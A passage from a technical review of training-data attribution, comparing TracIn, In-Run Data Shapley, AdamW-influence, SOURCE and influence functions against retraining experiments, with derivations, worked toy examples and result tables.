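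Hara and colleagues tested SGD-influence on classifiers trained on 200 examples of census records, newsgroup posts or handwritten digits. They retrained without each example in turn, keeping the starting weights and batches the same, and compared the estimated effects with the actual ones using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. SGD-influence did better than Koh and Liang's final-weights influence function on every dataset, scoring 0.93 to 0.95 against 0.70 to 0.85 for logistic regression, and 0.45 to 0.75 against 0.27 to 0.54 for networks with two layers of eight units. However, the test repeated the same run, which favoured a method with access to that run. Even with a complete record of the run, SGD-influence was only moderately accurate on two of the three tiny networks.

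Hara and colleagues also tried retracing only the last epoch, the last full pass through the data. Removing the images this shortcut scored as harmful improved the retrained classifiers about as much as removing those chosen by the full method. But they retrained normally for 19 epochs and left the images out only in the twentieth. A last-epoch method should do well on such a test, which gives little evidence about whether it can identify examples that mattered early in training.

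### TracIn

A much cheaper method is TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced. It credits an example with the fall in query loss at the updates that used it. If each update uses a single example, these credits add up exactly to the total fall in query loss over training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls that setting unrealistic, because training on one example at a time is far too slow. With larger batches, the method approximates the fall in loss by its slope and splits it among the examples:

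$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_m,z_q)=\sum_{t:\,z_m\in\mathcal{B}_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta_t)$$

A positive score means that the example helped. The sum still needs the weights at every update that used the example, so Garima and colleagues replaced those with a few saved checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z_m,z_q)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}\eta_i\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_q,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta_{t_i})$$

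*C* is the number of checkpoints. This version needs learning rates but no Hessian, though weighting the checkpoints equally gave similar results on one image task. It also needs no record of the data order, because it assumes that training uses every example once between checkpoints.

If only the last checkpoint is available, TracIn's sum has a single term. The learning rate is then the same for every example and can't affect the ranking, so examples are ranked by the dot product of two gradients at the final weights. TracIn with one final checkpoint is therefore a final-weights method.

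Garima and colleagues warn that using only the final model could give noisy results because its gradients are tiny. On handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full TracIn sum than the last checkpoint did. They also changed a tenth of the labels in the CIFAR-10 photographs and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. An early checkpoint mostly flagged mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one flagged more trucks, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. With several checkpoints, TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the top 20% of its ranking, while influence functions placed less than half there. Both methods used only the network's last layer. Finding wrong labels also doesn't test whether the scores predict the results of retraining.

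TracIn's weakness is that it ignores how later updates change the effect of earlier ones. In the toy model, C's scores for the three updates are 20, 4 and 0.5, so the first update gets over 80% of the credit. Unrolling showed that it accounts for only a third of C's effect on the final weight, because later updates would have made up for most of its absence. The toy model's large steps also inflate the total. The three flats' scores sum to 36.75, but the query loss falls by only 24.94. This inflation may be minor in practice, since Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual loss changes at individual updates on the digits.

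Garima and colleagues see an advantage in crediting examples for progress rather than for the effect of removal, because TracIn can then credit both copies of a duplicated document. This is reasonable for dividing up credit, but the effect of removing a document also depends on later updates. HYDRA keeps the unrolled formula but sets every Hessian to zero, so later updates don't alter an example's push on the weights. Bae and colleagues found that an accurate Hessian is important for good attribution, which suggests that this simplification makes HYDRA less accurate.

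### In-Run Data Shapley

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) computes scores while the model trains. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a group's payoff among its members by averaging what each member adds to every possible subgroup. Calculating it for a training set would normally require retraining the model on a huge number of subsets. Wang and colleagues instead divide the change in query loss at each update among the examples in its batch, then add up each example's shares across the run.

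Approximating the loss by its slope makes an example's share equal to the learning rate times a product of gradients, and the total matches the full TracIn score apart from a sign convention. A more precise version includes the curvature of the query loss, which reduces an example's credit when the batch contains others like it. On GPT2-small, the same backward pass that trains the model produced all the products for a batch, so the simpler version barely increased training time and the more precise one roughly doubled it.

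This efficiency depends on having the queries before training starts. A developer could use the method to track a fixed set of test questions, but an auditor could not use it to investigate something odd noticed after release. For such cases, Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the scores from saved checkpoints, which has the same checkpoint problem as TracIn. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also identifies the need for queries in advance as a limitation. Its own method, data value embedding, stores a vector for each example so that queries can come later.

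Wang and colleagues derived their formulas for SGD and used them to approximate Adam, a more complicated optimizer used in most modern training. They considered this approximation effective in their experiments, but later work casts doubt on it.

### Testing scores against the run they describe

Having the training record doesn't guarantee accurate scores. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the error directly. Their standard is the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect:

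$$\mathrm{TSLOO}(z_m;z_q)=\mathcal{L}(z_q,\theta'_T)-\mathcal{L}(z_q,\theta_T)$$

The weights θ′_T come from repeating the run with *z_m* missing from one update and everything else fixed, so almost any difference between the score and the measurement is the method's error.

This is a narrower quantity than the effect of deletion. When C misses only the first update, the toy weight ends 0.25 lower, exactly as unrolling predicts. When C misses all three, the weight ends 1.36 lower, which is more than the 0.75 sum of the three separate effects, because C also supplied most of the curvature that pulled the weight towards 3. (The calculation keeps dividing by three, as Hara and colleagues do, so this drop is larger than the one from retraining on two flats.) Flat D, the only one with a garden, is a more extreme case. If D misses one early update, the model still learns the value of a garden from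 D's later appearances. In a long run, the final effect is close to zero, and so is the unrolled derivative, although deleting D would leave the garden weight untrained. In pretraining that passes over the corpus once, missing one update has the same effect as deletion for a document that appears only once, because that update is the only one it contributes to.

Deng and colleagues sort errors into three classes:

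- Config-level errors arise when the formula doesn't match the actual training procedure, for example its optimizer, batches, data order or learning rates.
- Algorithm-level errors come from approximations in the calculation, above all treating the effect of a change as a straight line.
- System-level errors come from rounding and from hardware that doesn't repeat a calculation identically. They also affect the retraining used as the standard, and Deng and colleagues found them relatively small.

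A good training log records the batches and learning rates, which lets researchers correct most configuration errors. Errors from the optimizer are harder to correct, because SGD-influence assumes SGD and most language models are trained with AdamW.

### Treating AdamW as SGD

AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients, *m*, and another of their squares, *v*. It updates the weights as follows:

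$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\omega)\,\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\kappa}$$

The hats mark a correction for the first few updates, ω shrinks the weights slightly each time, and κ prevents division by zero. The division gives every weight its own step size. Suppose one weight usually has gradients of 1 and another has gradients of 0.01. SGD moves the first a hundred times as far, whereas AdamW moves both by similar amounts. A score that assumes SGD therefore greatly underestimates the influence of examples that acted through the second weight. It also leaves out the effect that an example's gradient has on later updates through the running averages.

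Deng and colleagues' correction, AdamW-influence, removes the example from the batch gradient and tracks how this changes the weights and AdamW's two running averages. It takes about three times the memory and computation of their version of SGD-influence and needs the optimizer's state at every update. For the larger models, they could track only random subsets of the weights, and they averaged the results over ten subsets. They also approximated the Hessian using products of gradients.

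They compared both methods with measured leave-one-out effects, using rank correlation. All the models in this table trained with AdamW:

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small fully connected network, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 10⁻⁴ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
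| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the influence formula to the optimizer helped in every row, and it raised the correlation by roughly 75% or more for the two language models. When Deng and colleagues trained with SGD instead, SGD-influence did better than AdamW-influence, scoring 0.707 against 0.047 on the fully connected network at a learning rate of 10⁻³. The gain therefore comes from using the formula that fits the training run, and knowing which optimizer the developer used matters as much as having the checkpoints.

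Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, found the same kind of mismatch, but its size is uncertain because they report the correlation between SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam as about 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another. For their Adam-aware scores, the correlation exceeded 0.99. That figure isn't comparable with Deng and colleagues' results, because Ding and colleagues add up loss changes at individual updates while holding the optimizer's past state fixed. Such changes are easier to predict than an effect measured after the rest of training.

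Even the corrected scores are often poor. The Llama model's correlation of 0.276 at the higher learning rate is weak for a method with access to the weights, batches and optimizer states of the whole run. Following random subsets may account for some of the error in the language models. The samples are also small, with 50 measured examples per run for each language model. Deng and colleagues didn't include final-weights influence functions in this comparison, so the results can't show how much better or worse those would have done.

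### Why error grows with the learning rate and the remaining run

After correcting for the optimizer, Deng and colleagues traced most of the remaining error on the fully connected network to the predicted change in the weights. Unrolling assumes that the run without the example has the same curvature as the original run. This is exactly true in the toy model, where curvature is constant, but in a neural network the curvature changes as the weights move, so every bracket in the product is slightly wrong.

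For AdamW, they estimate the new error that update *t* adds to weight *i* as

$$|r_{t,i}|\sim\eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}+\frac{[H_t\delta_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right)$$

Here δ_t is the predicted shift in the weights. The error from each update scales with the learning rate and the square of the shift. All else equal, doubling the learning rate also doubles the shift, so the error becomes about eight times as large. These errors accumulate until training ends, so more of them affect the score of an example that is followed by more updates. The sum of the estimated errors ranked the true errors well on two small networks trained on digits, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.89. A developer could use this sum to flag untrustworthy scores without retraining.

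The measurements mostly fit this account. On the digit networks, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within late batches almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested, and ranked those within earlier batches less well. Run length mattered even in the very short language-model runs. GPT-2 trained for 48 updates on 512 sequences of 256 tokens, and for 96 updates on twice as many sequences. Doubling the length cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 10⁻⁵. The trend has exceptions, such as a convolutional network for which attribution was slightly less accurate at 10⁻⁶ than at 10⁻⁵.

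In a related experiment, Deng and colleagues used the scores to choose training data during the run, selecting half of each candidate batch by predicting each example's effect on the loss a fixed number of updates ahead. Predicting 5 updates ahead worked best at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 updates at 10⁻³ and 25 updates at 10⁻⁴. Looking further ahead captured more of an example's eventual effect, but beyond these points the extra error seems to have outweighed the gain.

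Examples from early in pretraining are therefore the hardest to score. Almost the whole run comes after them, often hundreds of thousands of updates, and the learning rate usually peaks soon after the start. Hara and colleagues' worst-case error bound for neural networks grows exponentially with the square root of the number of updates, even if longer runs use smaller learning rates. Worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, though, and some features of pretraining should reduce the error. Its batches are much larger than the 32 sequences Deng and colleagues used for GPT-2, so each document changes the weights less, and later updates erase much of that change in steep directions. Deng and colleagues tested no model with more than a billion weights, and their runs were too short to show whether these effects outweigh the growth in error.

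For these early documents, using a complete training record to replay the run is more dependable than using it in the formula. A developer can restart training at the update that used the document, leave the document out and measure the result, but for a document near the beginning this takes almost as much compute as pretraining the model again.

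## When does theory say the two approaches should agree?

Influence functions and unrolled differentiation both estimate how the final weights would change if one example counted slightly less. Under some conditions they give the same result. Bae and colleagues simplified unrolling and got something close to an influence function, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that unrolling converges to an influence function if training continues long enough. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* argues in an appendix that real training almost never meets the conditions for the two to agree.

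### From unrolling to SOURCE

Bae and colleagues first average the unrolled derivative over random batch orders, because an example's effect can vary from run to run. If each batch contains *b* examples drawn from *N*, an example appears on average *b*/*N* times per update, and each appearance shifts the weights by η/*b* times its gradient. The average shift per update is therefore η/*N* times the gradient.

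They then cut training into segments and simplify what happens inside each one:

- The example's average gradient and the average Hessian stay the same throughout the segment, and every update uses the segment's mean learning rate.
- The gradients and Hessians at different updates are statistically independent. This ignores the fact that the weights at one update are close to the weights at the next.

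Consider one direction in weight space with curvature σ. As in exact unrolling, every later update multiplies a push by 1 − ησ. Adding up the pushes from a segment of *K* updates gives a geometric series, where *ḡ* is the example's average gradient in that direction:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\eta\,(1-\eta\sigma)^{j}\,\bar g \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^{K}}{\sigma}\,\bar g \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}\,\bar g$$

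The last step replaces the power with an exponential, which is accurate when ησ is small. Any later segment multiplies the result by its own factor of e^(−ηKσ). With many directions at once, the same functions apply to the segment's average Hessian *H̄*, and the predicted shift in the weights after deleting the example is

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar S_L\cdots\bar S_{\ell+1}\,\bar r_\ell,\qquad \bar S_\ell=e^{-\eta_\ell K_\ell \bar H_\ell},\qquad \bar r_\ell=\big(I-\bar S_\ell\big)\bar H_\ell^{-1}\bar g_\ell$$

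This method, called SOURCE, needs only a few checkpoints per segment to estimate the averages. EK-FAC supplies the directions and their curvatures, so the exponential only has to be applied to the individual curvatures.

The toy model with three flats shows how much accuracy the simplifications can lose. Over its three updates the factor is (1 − 0.5³)/4, or about 0.22, and flat C's average gradient is −14. Treating the run as one segment predicts that leaving out C lowers the weight by 1.02, whereas exact unrolling gives 0.75. The average gradient overstates the effect because C's largest gradient came first, so its effect on the weight faded the most. Using C's gradient at the final weight, −3, with the same factor predicts a drop of only 0.22. Three segments of one update each would reproduce exact unrolling, so adding segments improves accuracy but requires more storage.

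### Damping stands for the length of training

In steep directions the exponential is close to zero and the factor is close to 1/σ, just as in an undamped influence function. In flat directions the factor approaches η*K*. A run of *K* updates can't move the weights further than η*K* times a constant gradient, however flat the loss is. A damped influence function has the same two limits if the damping constant is set by the length of the run:

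$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sigma+\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\eta K}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 updates, η*K* is 10 and λ is 0.1. The factors that multiply the gradient are then:

| Curvature σ | Unrolled | Damped, λ = 0.1 | Undamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 100 |

In the flattest direction, the undamped formula is too large by a factor of more than ten, because it describes where the weights would settle after unlimited training. The damped factor is at most about 23% below the unrolled one in every direction, for any learning rate and run length. The gap is largest where σ is about 1.8 times λ. With only one segment, SOURCE is therefore nearly a damped influence function. The main difference is that SOURCE averages the gradient and curvature over the run, while an influence function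 takes both from the final weights.

Researchers usually tune the damping constant by hand or use a rule of thumb, but here it equals one divided by the sum of the learning rates over the run. Someone who has the final weights but no earlier checkpoints can calculate it from the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of a layer's average curvature, which corresponds to a run whose learning rates add up to ten divided by that average. The influence functions that Bae and colleagues compared with SOURCE had a damping constant of 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a sum of 100 million. Some of SOURCE's advantage in those experiments may therefore come from better damping rather than from the extra checkpoints.

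For optimizers such as AdamW, Bae and colleagues multiply the gradients by a matrix *P* that holds each weight's step size, and treat *P* as constant within a segment. Applying the same damped approximation then gives

$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac{1}{N}\big(\bar H+\lambda P^{-1}\big)^{-1}\bar g$$

AdamW's step size for a weight is roughly one divided by the typical size of its gradients, so the damping on each weight should be proportional to that size. Using the same damping for every weight suits SGD instead. As the run gets very long, λ goes to zero and *P* drops out of the formula, so the choice of optimizer matters mainly in directions where training hasn't finished. Holding *P* fixed also leaves out how an example changes AdamW's running averages, an effect that AdamW-influence tracks.

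### A second stage of training

Many models go through several training stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Suppose a second stage of 100 updates follows the first, with new data but the same learning rate and curvature. In the direction with curvature 1, the second stage multiplies the first stage's influence by e^(−10), or about 0.00005. In the direction with curvature 0.01, it multiplies that influence by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. The second stage therefore removes almost all of the first stage's influence in steep directions but little of it in flat ones.

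A one-segment formula pools both datasets and treats the 200 updates as a single stage. If the datasets are the same size and a document's gradient is constant, the factors are as follows, each relative to the number of documents in one stage:

| Curvature σ | Document in stage one only | Document in stage two only | One segment for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

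The one-segment factor is the average of the two true factors. In the flat direction, both documents still get about the right score. In the steep direction, the formula halves the second-stage document's effect and overstates the first-stage document's effect by a factor of about 11,000. A ranking based on one segment could therefore attribute behaviour to a pretraining document even though fine-tuning has since changed that behaviour.

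Using only the final weights adds another problem, because the formula assumes they are optimal for both the pretraining and fine-tuning data. Models often get worse at earlier material when they train on something new (catastrophic forgetting). If a fine-tuned model has forgotten a pretraining document, its gradient on that document can be large again. The influence function then combines a gradient produced by fine-tuning with curvature that wasn't there when the model learned the document.

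With two segments, SOURCE avoids the pooling. It calculates the document's effect within the first stage and multiplies that by the decay over the second. This requires checkpoints from both stages and a record of which dataset each document came from, but not a record of the exact update that used the document. Within a segment, SOURCE still averages over all the points at which the document could have appeared.

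### Influence functions as the limit of a long run

As *K* grows, the unrolled factor approaches 1/σ and the damping goes to zero, which suggests that unrolling becomes a classical influence function if training never stops. This argument assumes fixed gradients and curvature, but both change in a neural network. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved a version of the result that allows for these changes.

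They follow the response *r_t*, the derivative of the weights at update *t* as an example loses weight. With the batch size *b* and the batch Hessian *H_t* from before, it changes at each update as follows:

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\delta_t\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta_t)$$

Here δ_t is 1 if the batch contains the example and 0 otherwise. The response settles when the decay from curvature and the new pushes from the example balance on average. The theorem states that, as training continues, it approaches

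$$\frac{1}{N}\,H^{+}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)+n$$

The weights θ* are the local minimum where the run ends, and *H* is the Hessian of the average loss there. The pseudoinverse *H*⁺ inverts the Hessian in curved directions and maps the exactly flat ones to zero. The first term is the influence function's prediction for deleting the example. The second term, *n*, lies entirely in the flat directions.

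The theorem doesn't require the loss to be convex or have a single minimum. Its conditions are listed below, each with an assessment of whether ordinary language-model pretraining meets it.

| Assumption | Does pretraining meet it? |
|---|---|
| The Hessian of the average loss and the gradient of the example's loss are bounded and Lipschitz continuous, so neither changes faster than a fixed rate as the weights move. | Plausible for a network with smooth components, over the range of weights that a stable run visits. |
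| The learning rates are positive and add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number. | No, since a real run stops. |
| The weights and the response stay bounded, with probability 1. | Likely for the weights in a stable run, unknown for the response. |
| At every local minimum, the example's gradient lies in the span of the Hessian, so it doesn't pull in exactly flat directions. | Plausible, because each document adds curvature of its own, but hard to check. |
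| Across all local minima, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian stay above some fixed positive number. | Unknown. Very small curvatures would also make convergence extremely slow. |
| There is a compact neighbourhood of the minima from which gradient flow, or gradient descent in infinitely small steps, converges uniformly to minima. The distance to the endpoint, added up over time, stays below a fixed bound. | Unknown, and pretraining usually stops well before the weights settle. |

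Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe the first three as standard and the last as the most technically meaningful. They stress that the last is much weaker than the usual requirement of strong convexity, under which the loss curves upwards in every direction everywhere. The theorem also covers only runs that end at a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the response would diverge.

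The theory also assumes that training uses SGD and draws every batch independently from the whole training set. Most language models instead train with AdamW, and developers often go through most of a corpus only once. With independent draws, a document keeps reappearing, and its repeated updates balance the decay of its effect between appearances. If a document appears only once, its effect mostly fades afterward in directions where the loss is curved, so it won't settle at the value the influence function predicts, no matter how long training continues. The influence function may still approximate the average effect over all the points in training at which the document could have appeared.

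### What the limit leaves out

The term *n* may not converge, and it generally depends on the path the weights took. In generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, it is zero throughout training and the two approaches agree exactly. In a neural network, the loss may be flat in some direction at the end of training but curved in that direction earlier. If an early document has an effect in such a direction, later updates may never remove it, and an influence function computed on the final weights can't recover it.

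Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared the two methods on the concrete-strength data. The correlation between the methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training, and smaller learning rates gave better agreement, which is consistent with the theorem. The query gradients had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so *n* barely affected the predictions. These results are good support for the theorem on one small regression task, but they give little evidence about a language model that trains in several stages and stops early.

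The two methods can also agree without either predicting the effect of deletion. After a long run, both score flat D, the only one with a garden, at about zero, even though deleting it would leave the garden weight untrained. Both methods estimate the effect of giving D slightly less weight, which here differs from the effect of deleting it. This may be why Wei and colleagues found almost no relation between gradient-based scores and retraining from scratch on the concrete data, even though two gradient-based methods agreed closely with each other there. Differences in the experiments could also explain it.

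### Predicting the spread of retrained models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat deleting an example as a change to the distribution of trained models. They define the example's distributional influence as the difference between the distributions of query measurements with and without it. This difference can be a shift in the mean, an increase in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other.

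To approximate a sample of models trained without the example, one trains several models on the full dataset with different random seeds, calculates the example's response in each (the estimated change in the final weights if the example were removed), and adds that response to the model's weights. This avoids retraining on altered data. Unrolling can supply the responses, and the theorem justifies using the influence function, which takes less compute, late in training.

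This approach can succeed where predictions about individual models fail. Suppose half of all runs end with a weight of 1 and half with a weight of 5, and removing an example moves these endpoints to 1.1 and 5.1. With a fixed batch size, removing an example also shifts every later example in the data order, and this small change can send a run to the other endpoint. A model that ended at 1 might then end at 5.1 when retrained with the same seed. An influence function would predict 1.1, which is badly wrong for that run, but predictions from many runs would still describe the new distribution correctly.

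The prediction would be wrong if removing the example also changed how often runs end at each point, say from 50% each to 80% and 20%. An influence function estimates only a small shift in each model near the point where its run ended, so it can't account for runs that would end at the other point.

A second theorem shows this limit. Mlodozeniec and colleagues model the final weights with a Boltzmann distribution, which gives higher probability to weights with lower loss, and study the case where almost all of the probability sits at the global minima. Of all small, smooth shifts of the weights, the one given by influence functions then comes closest to the distribution without the example, up to errors that shrink with the square of the change in the example's weight in the loss. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.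 The theorem assumes that the example's loss is the same at every global minimum. If it weren't, downweighting the example would favour some minima over others, and influence functions can't represent that change in odds.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose 5,000 images to remove from CIFAR-10, then retrained a vision transformer on the rest. They used ten random seeds and chose the images either separately for each seed or from scores averaged across all ten models. Both methods improved test accuracy over training on all the data, and averaging improved it more. They take this as support for the distributional view, although averaging also removes noise from the scores and might help for that reason alone.

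They also argue that deleting single examples is a noisy test rather than an invalid one. Predicted and actual outcomes were almost uncorrelated for individual models but closely correlated when averaged over many seeds. Those predictions came from unrolling, so the comparison doesn't directly test influence functions.

A developer usually does only one full pretraining run for a large language model. That run gives one sample from the distribution, which isn't enough to estimate its spread.

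### The case that the conditions rarely hold

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* starts from the position of someone who has only the final weights and doesn't know which update used a document. Its appendix fixes a sequence of *T* batches without the document, adds the document to one of them at random, and averages the unrolled score over every possible position. This average simplifies to an influence function under the following conditions:

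- The weights at every update are approximately equal to the final weights, wherever the document appears.
- The Hessian at every update is approximately equal to the average Hessian at the final weights.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The run is long, and the learning rate is small enough for the geometric series to converge.

The derivation then proceeds as in SOURCE with one segment and unlimited training. The paper calls these conditions "overly simplistic" because weights and curvature change a lot during training and developers deliberately vary the learning rate. It concludes that influence functions are inadequate for estimating leave-one-out effects.

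The criticism of the conditions is fair, but the conclusion is stronger than the derivation supports. The appendix shows that these conditions are sufficient for a match, not that they are necessary. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a theorem with a similar formula that allows the weights to move far and the learning rate to fall, so the first three conditions can't all be necessary.

The worked example shows why the early weights may not matter. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, any push from more than 50 updates before the end has shrunk to less than 1% of its original size, so gradients and curvature only have to match their final values over roughly the last 50 updates. With a curvature of 0.01, the same decay takes about 5,000 updates. If the run is shorter than that, pushes from the whole run still affect the final weights, and the gradients would have to stay the same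 throughout. The objection is therefore weak for steep directions late in a long stage, but strong for flat directions, where the effects of early training last longest.

The same paper proves that unrolling stays accurate in long runs, but for a kind of training that the limit theorem excludes. It bounds the error of the unrolled estimate by a constant that doesn't depend on the number of updates, which improves on the bound that Hara and colleagues derived. The proof assumes that the learning rate at update *t* is *C*/√(*Tt*), where *C* is a constant, and that the curvature falls over time. With that schedule, the learning rates add up to about 2*C* even in an extremely long run, whereas the limit theorem needs them to add up to infinity. By the SOURCE formula, the damping constant would stay at about 1/(2*C*), so longer training wouldn't bring unrolling any closer to an undamped influence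 function.

The two analyses also have different targets. Mlodozeniec and colleagues study how a distribution of models responds when an example gets less weight throughout training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* focuses on the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which it describes as more useful to people who deploy one particular model. Influence functions are flawed for that purpose however well the model converges, because they give two identical documents the same score even if the model saw one at the start of training and the other at the end.

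The two papers' mathematical results are therefore compatible, and neither gives a reason to expect agreement in ordinary pretraining. Fine-tuning comes closer to the theorem's conditions if it makes many passes over a small dataset and runs until the weights settle. Even then, the theorem applies only to the fine-tuning examples, because fine-tuning no longer uses the pretraining data.

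## Which approach better predicts what happens when a model is retrained?

In retraining experiments, methods that use the training run usually predict the results better than EK-FAC influence functions computed at the final weights. As expected from the theory, the difference is largest for models that stopped training early or trained on one dataset after another. But part of the difference comes from how researchers computed the influence functions, and a better curvature solver improves them without extra checkpoints.

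### Models trained close to convergence

Bae and colleagues ran a broad comparison of SOURCE and influence functions. Their largest model was GPT-2, with about 120 million weights.

| Task | Model | Retrainings per subset |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting concrete strength and Parkinson's symptoms | Three-layer network | 100 |
| Classifying digits (MNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST) | Three-layer network | 10 |
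| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-9 | 20 |
| Classifying sentences and sentence pairs (three datasets) | BERT, fine-tuned | 5 |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 5 |

The main results come from retraining on 100 random halves of each training set, with several random seeds per half. That took 10,000 runs for each regression task and 500 for GPT-2. Each method's LDS is the rank correlation between its predictions and the outcomes averaged over seeds. The outcome was the absolute error for regression, the loss for GPT-2, and, for classifiers, the margin by which the model favoured the correct class.

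The influence functions used EK-FAC at the last checkpoint. SOURCE and TracIn used the same six checkpoints, which SOURCE grouped into three equal segments for the early, middle and late parts of training. Bae and colleagues also tested TRAK, which compresses gradients with random projections before accounting for curvature, and a simple search by similarity of the models' internal representations.

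With scores from a single trained model, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. On FashionMNIST the scores were:

| Method | What it uses from the run | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | Final weights | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | Final weights | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA | Weights at every update | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | Six checkpoints | 0.20 | 0.21 |
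| EK-FAC influence function | Final weights | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE with averaged weights | Six checkpoints | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | Six checkpoints | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Checkpoints alone don't explain SOURCE's lead. HYDRA and TracIn also use the training run, but they don't account for curvature, and on this task both scored lower than influence functions, which account for curvature using only the final weights.

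Bae and colleagues also tried estimating influence directly by retraining. They trained 512 models on random halves of the data and compared the average outcome with and without each image. This method scored only 0.11. The training set had about 6,000 images, so the effect of any one image was small compared with the effect of the thousands of others that changed. Gradient-based methods avoid this noise, so they can outperform a method that uses hundreds of retrained models.

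SOURCE requires about six times the computation of an influence function because it calculates gradients and curvature at six checkpoints. Another version averages the weights of the checkpoints in each segment, which reduces the computation to about three times that of an influence function. This version beat influence functions on all four tasks where Bae and colleagues tested it, though it generally scored below full SOURCE.

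### Averaging over several trained models

The last column of the table averages each method's scores over ten models trained with different random seeds. TRAK combines models in its own way, with each trained on half the data. Averaging raised the influence function's result from 0.30 to 0.45, almost level with SOURCE's on a single model. Across the tasks, TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE gained the most.

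Averaging scores across models helps partly because the LDS compares them with outcomes that are averaged over several seeds. Scores from one model also reflect the peculiarities of that model's training run, and averaging removes some of these.

Averaging over final weights from several training runs is a less realistic remedy for a large language model. Ten sets of final weights require ten runs, whereas six checkpoints can be saved from one, and someone who downloads a published model has only one set of final weights. Averaging is more practical for fine-tuning, which a developer can realistically repeat from the same pretrained weights, but this doesn't average over the randomness of pretraining.

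With ten models, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. In the subset-removal test on CIFAR-10, however, deleting the images SOURCE ranked highest caused more misclassifications than deleting the top-ranked images of any other method. So a method can be good at finding the most important examples without being the best at predicting the effect of removing a random half of the data.

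### Models stopped after three epochs

Bae and colleagues designed two further tests to be difficult for influence functions. One used models far from convergence. For this test, they replaced 30% of the targets in the concrete data with random values and randomly relabelled 30% of the FashionMNIST images, then stopped training after three epochs to avoid overfitting. TracIn had done worse than influence functions on the earlier tasks, but it did better here. SOURCE did best, and in most of the tests with early stopping or successive datasets, its scores from one model beat the other methods' scores from ten.

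The SOURCE formula suggests why the order changed. Bae and colleagues trained with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and here made the effective learning rate ten times the nominal one. By the formula, the learning rates in the three-epoch FashionMNIST run add up to about 28, and those in the ordinary 20-epoch run to about 560. An example's gradient is then multiplied by the following factors, depending on the curvature:

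| Curvature | Three epochs | Twenty epochs | Influence function with almost no damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 99.6 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 430 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 28 | 547 | 10,000 |

After three epochs, the factor is nearly the same in all the flatter directions. TracIn weights every direction equally, so it is about right in those directions. The influence functions in these experiments used a damping constant of only 10⁻⁸, which gives the factors in the last column. At a curvature of 0.001, their factor is about 36 times too large for the short run but only 2.3 times too large for the long one. The real errors may be smaller, because examples often have only small gradients in the flattest directions.

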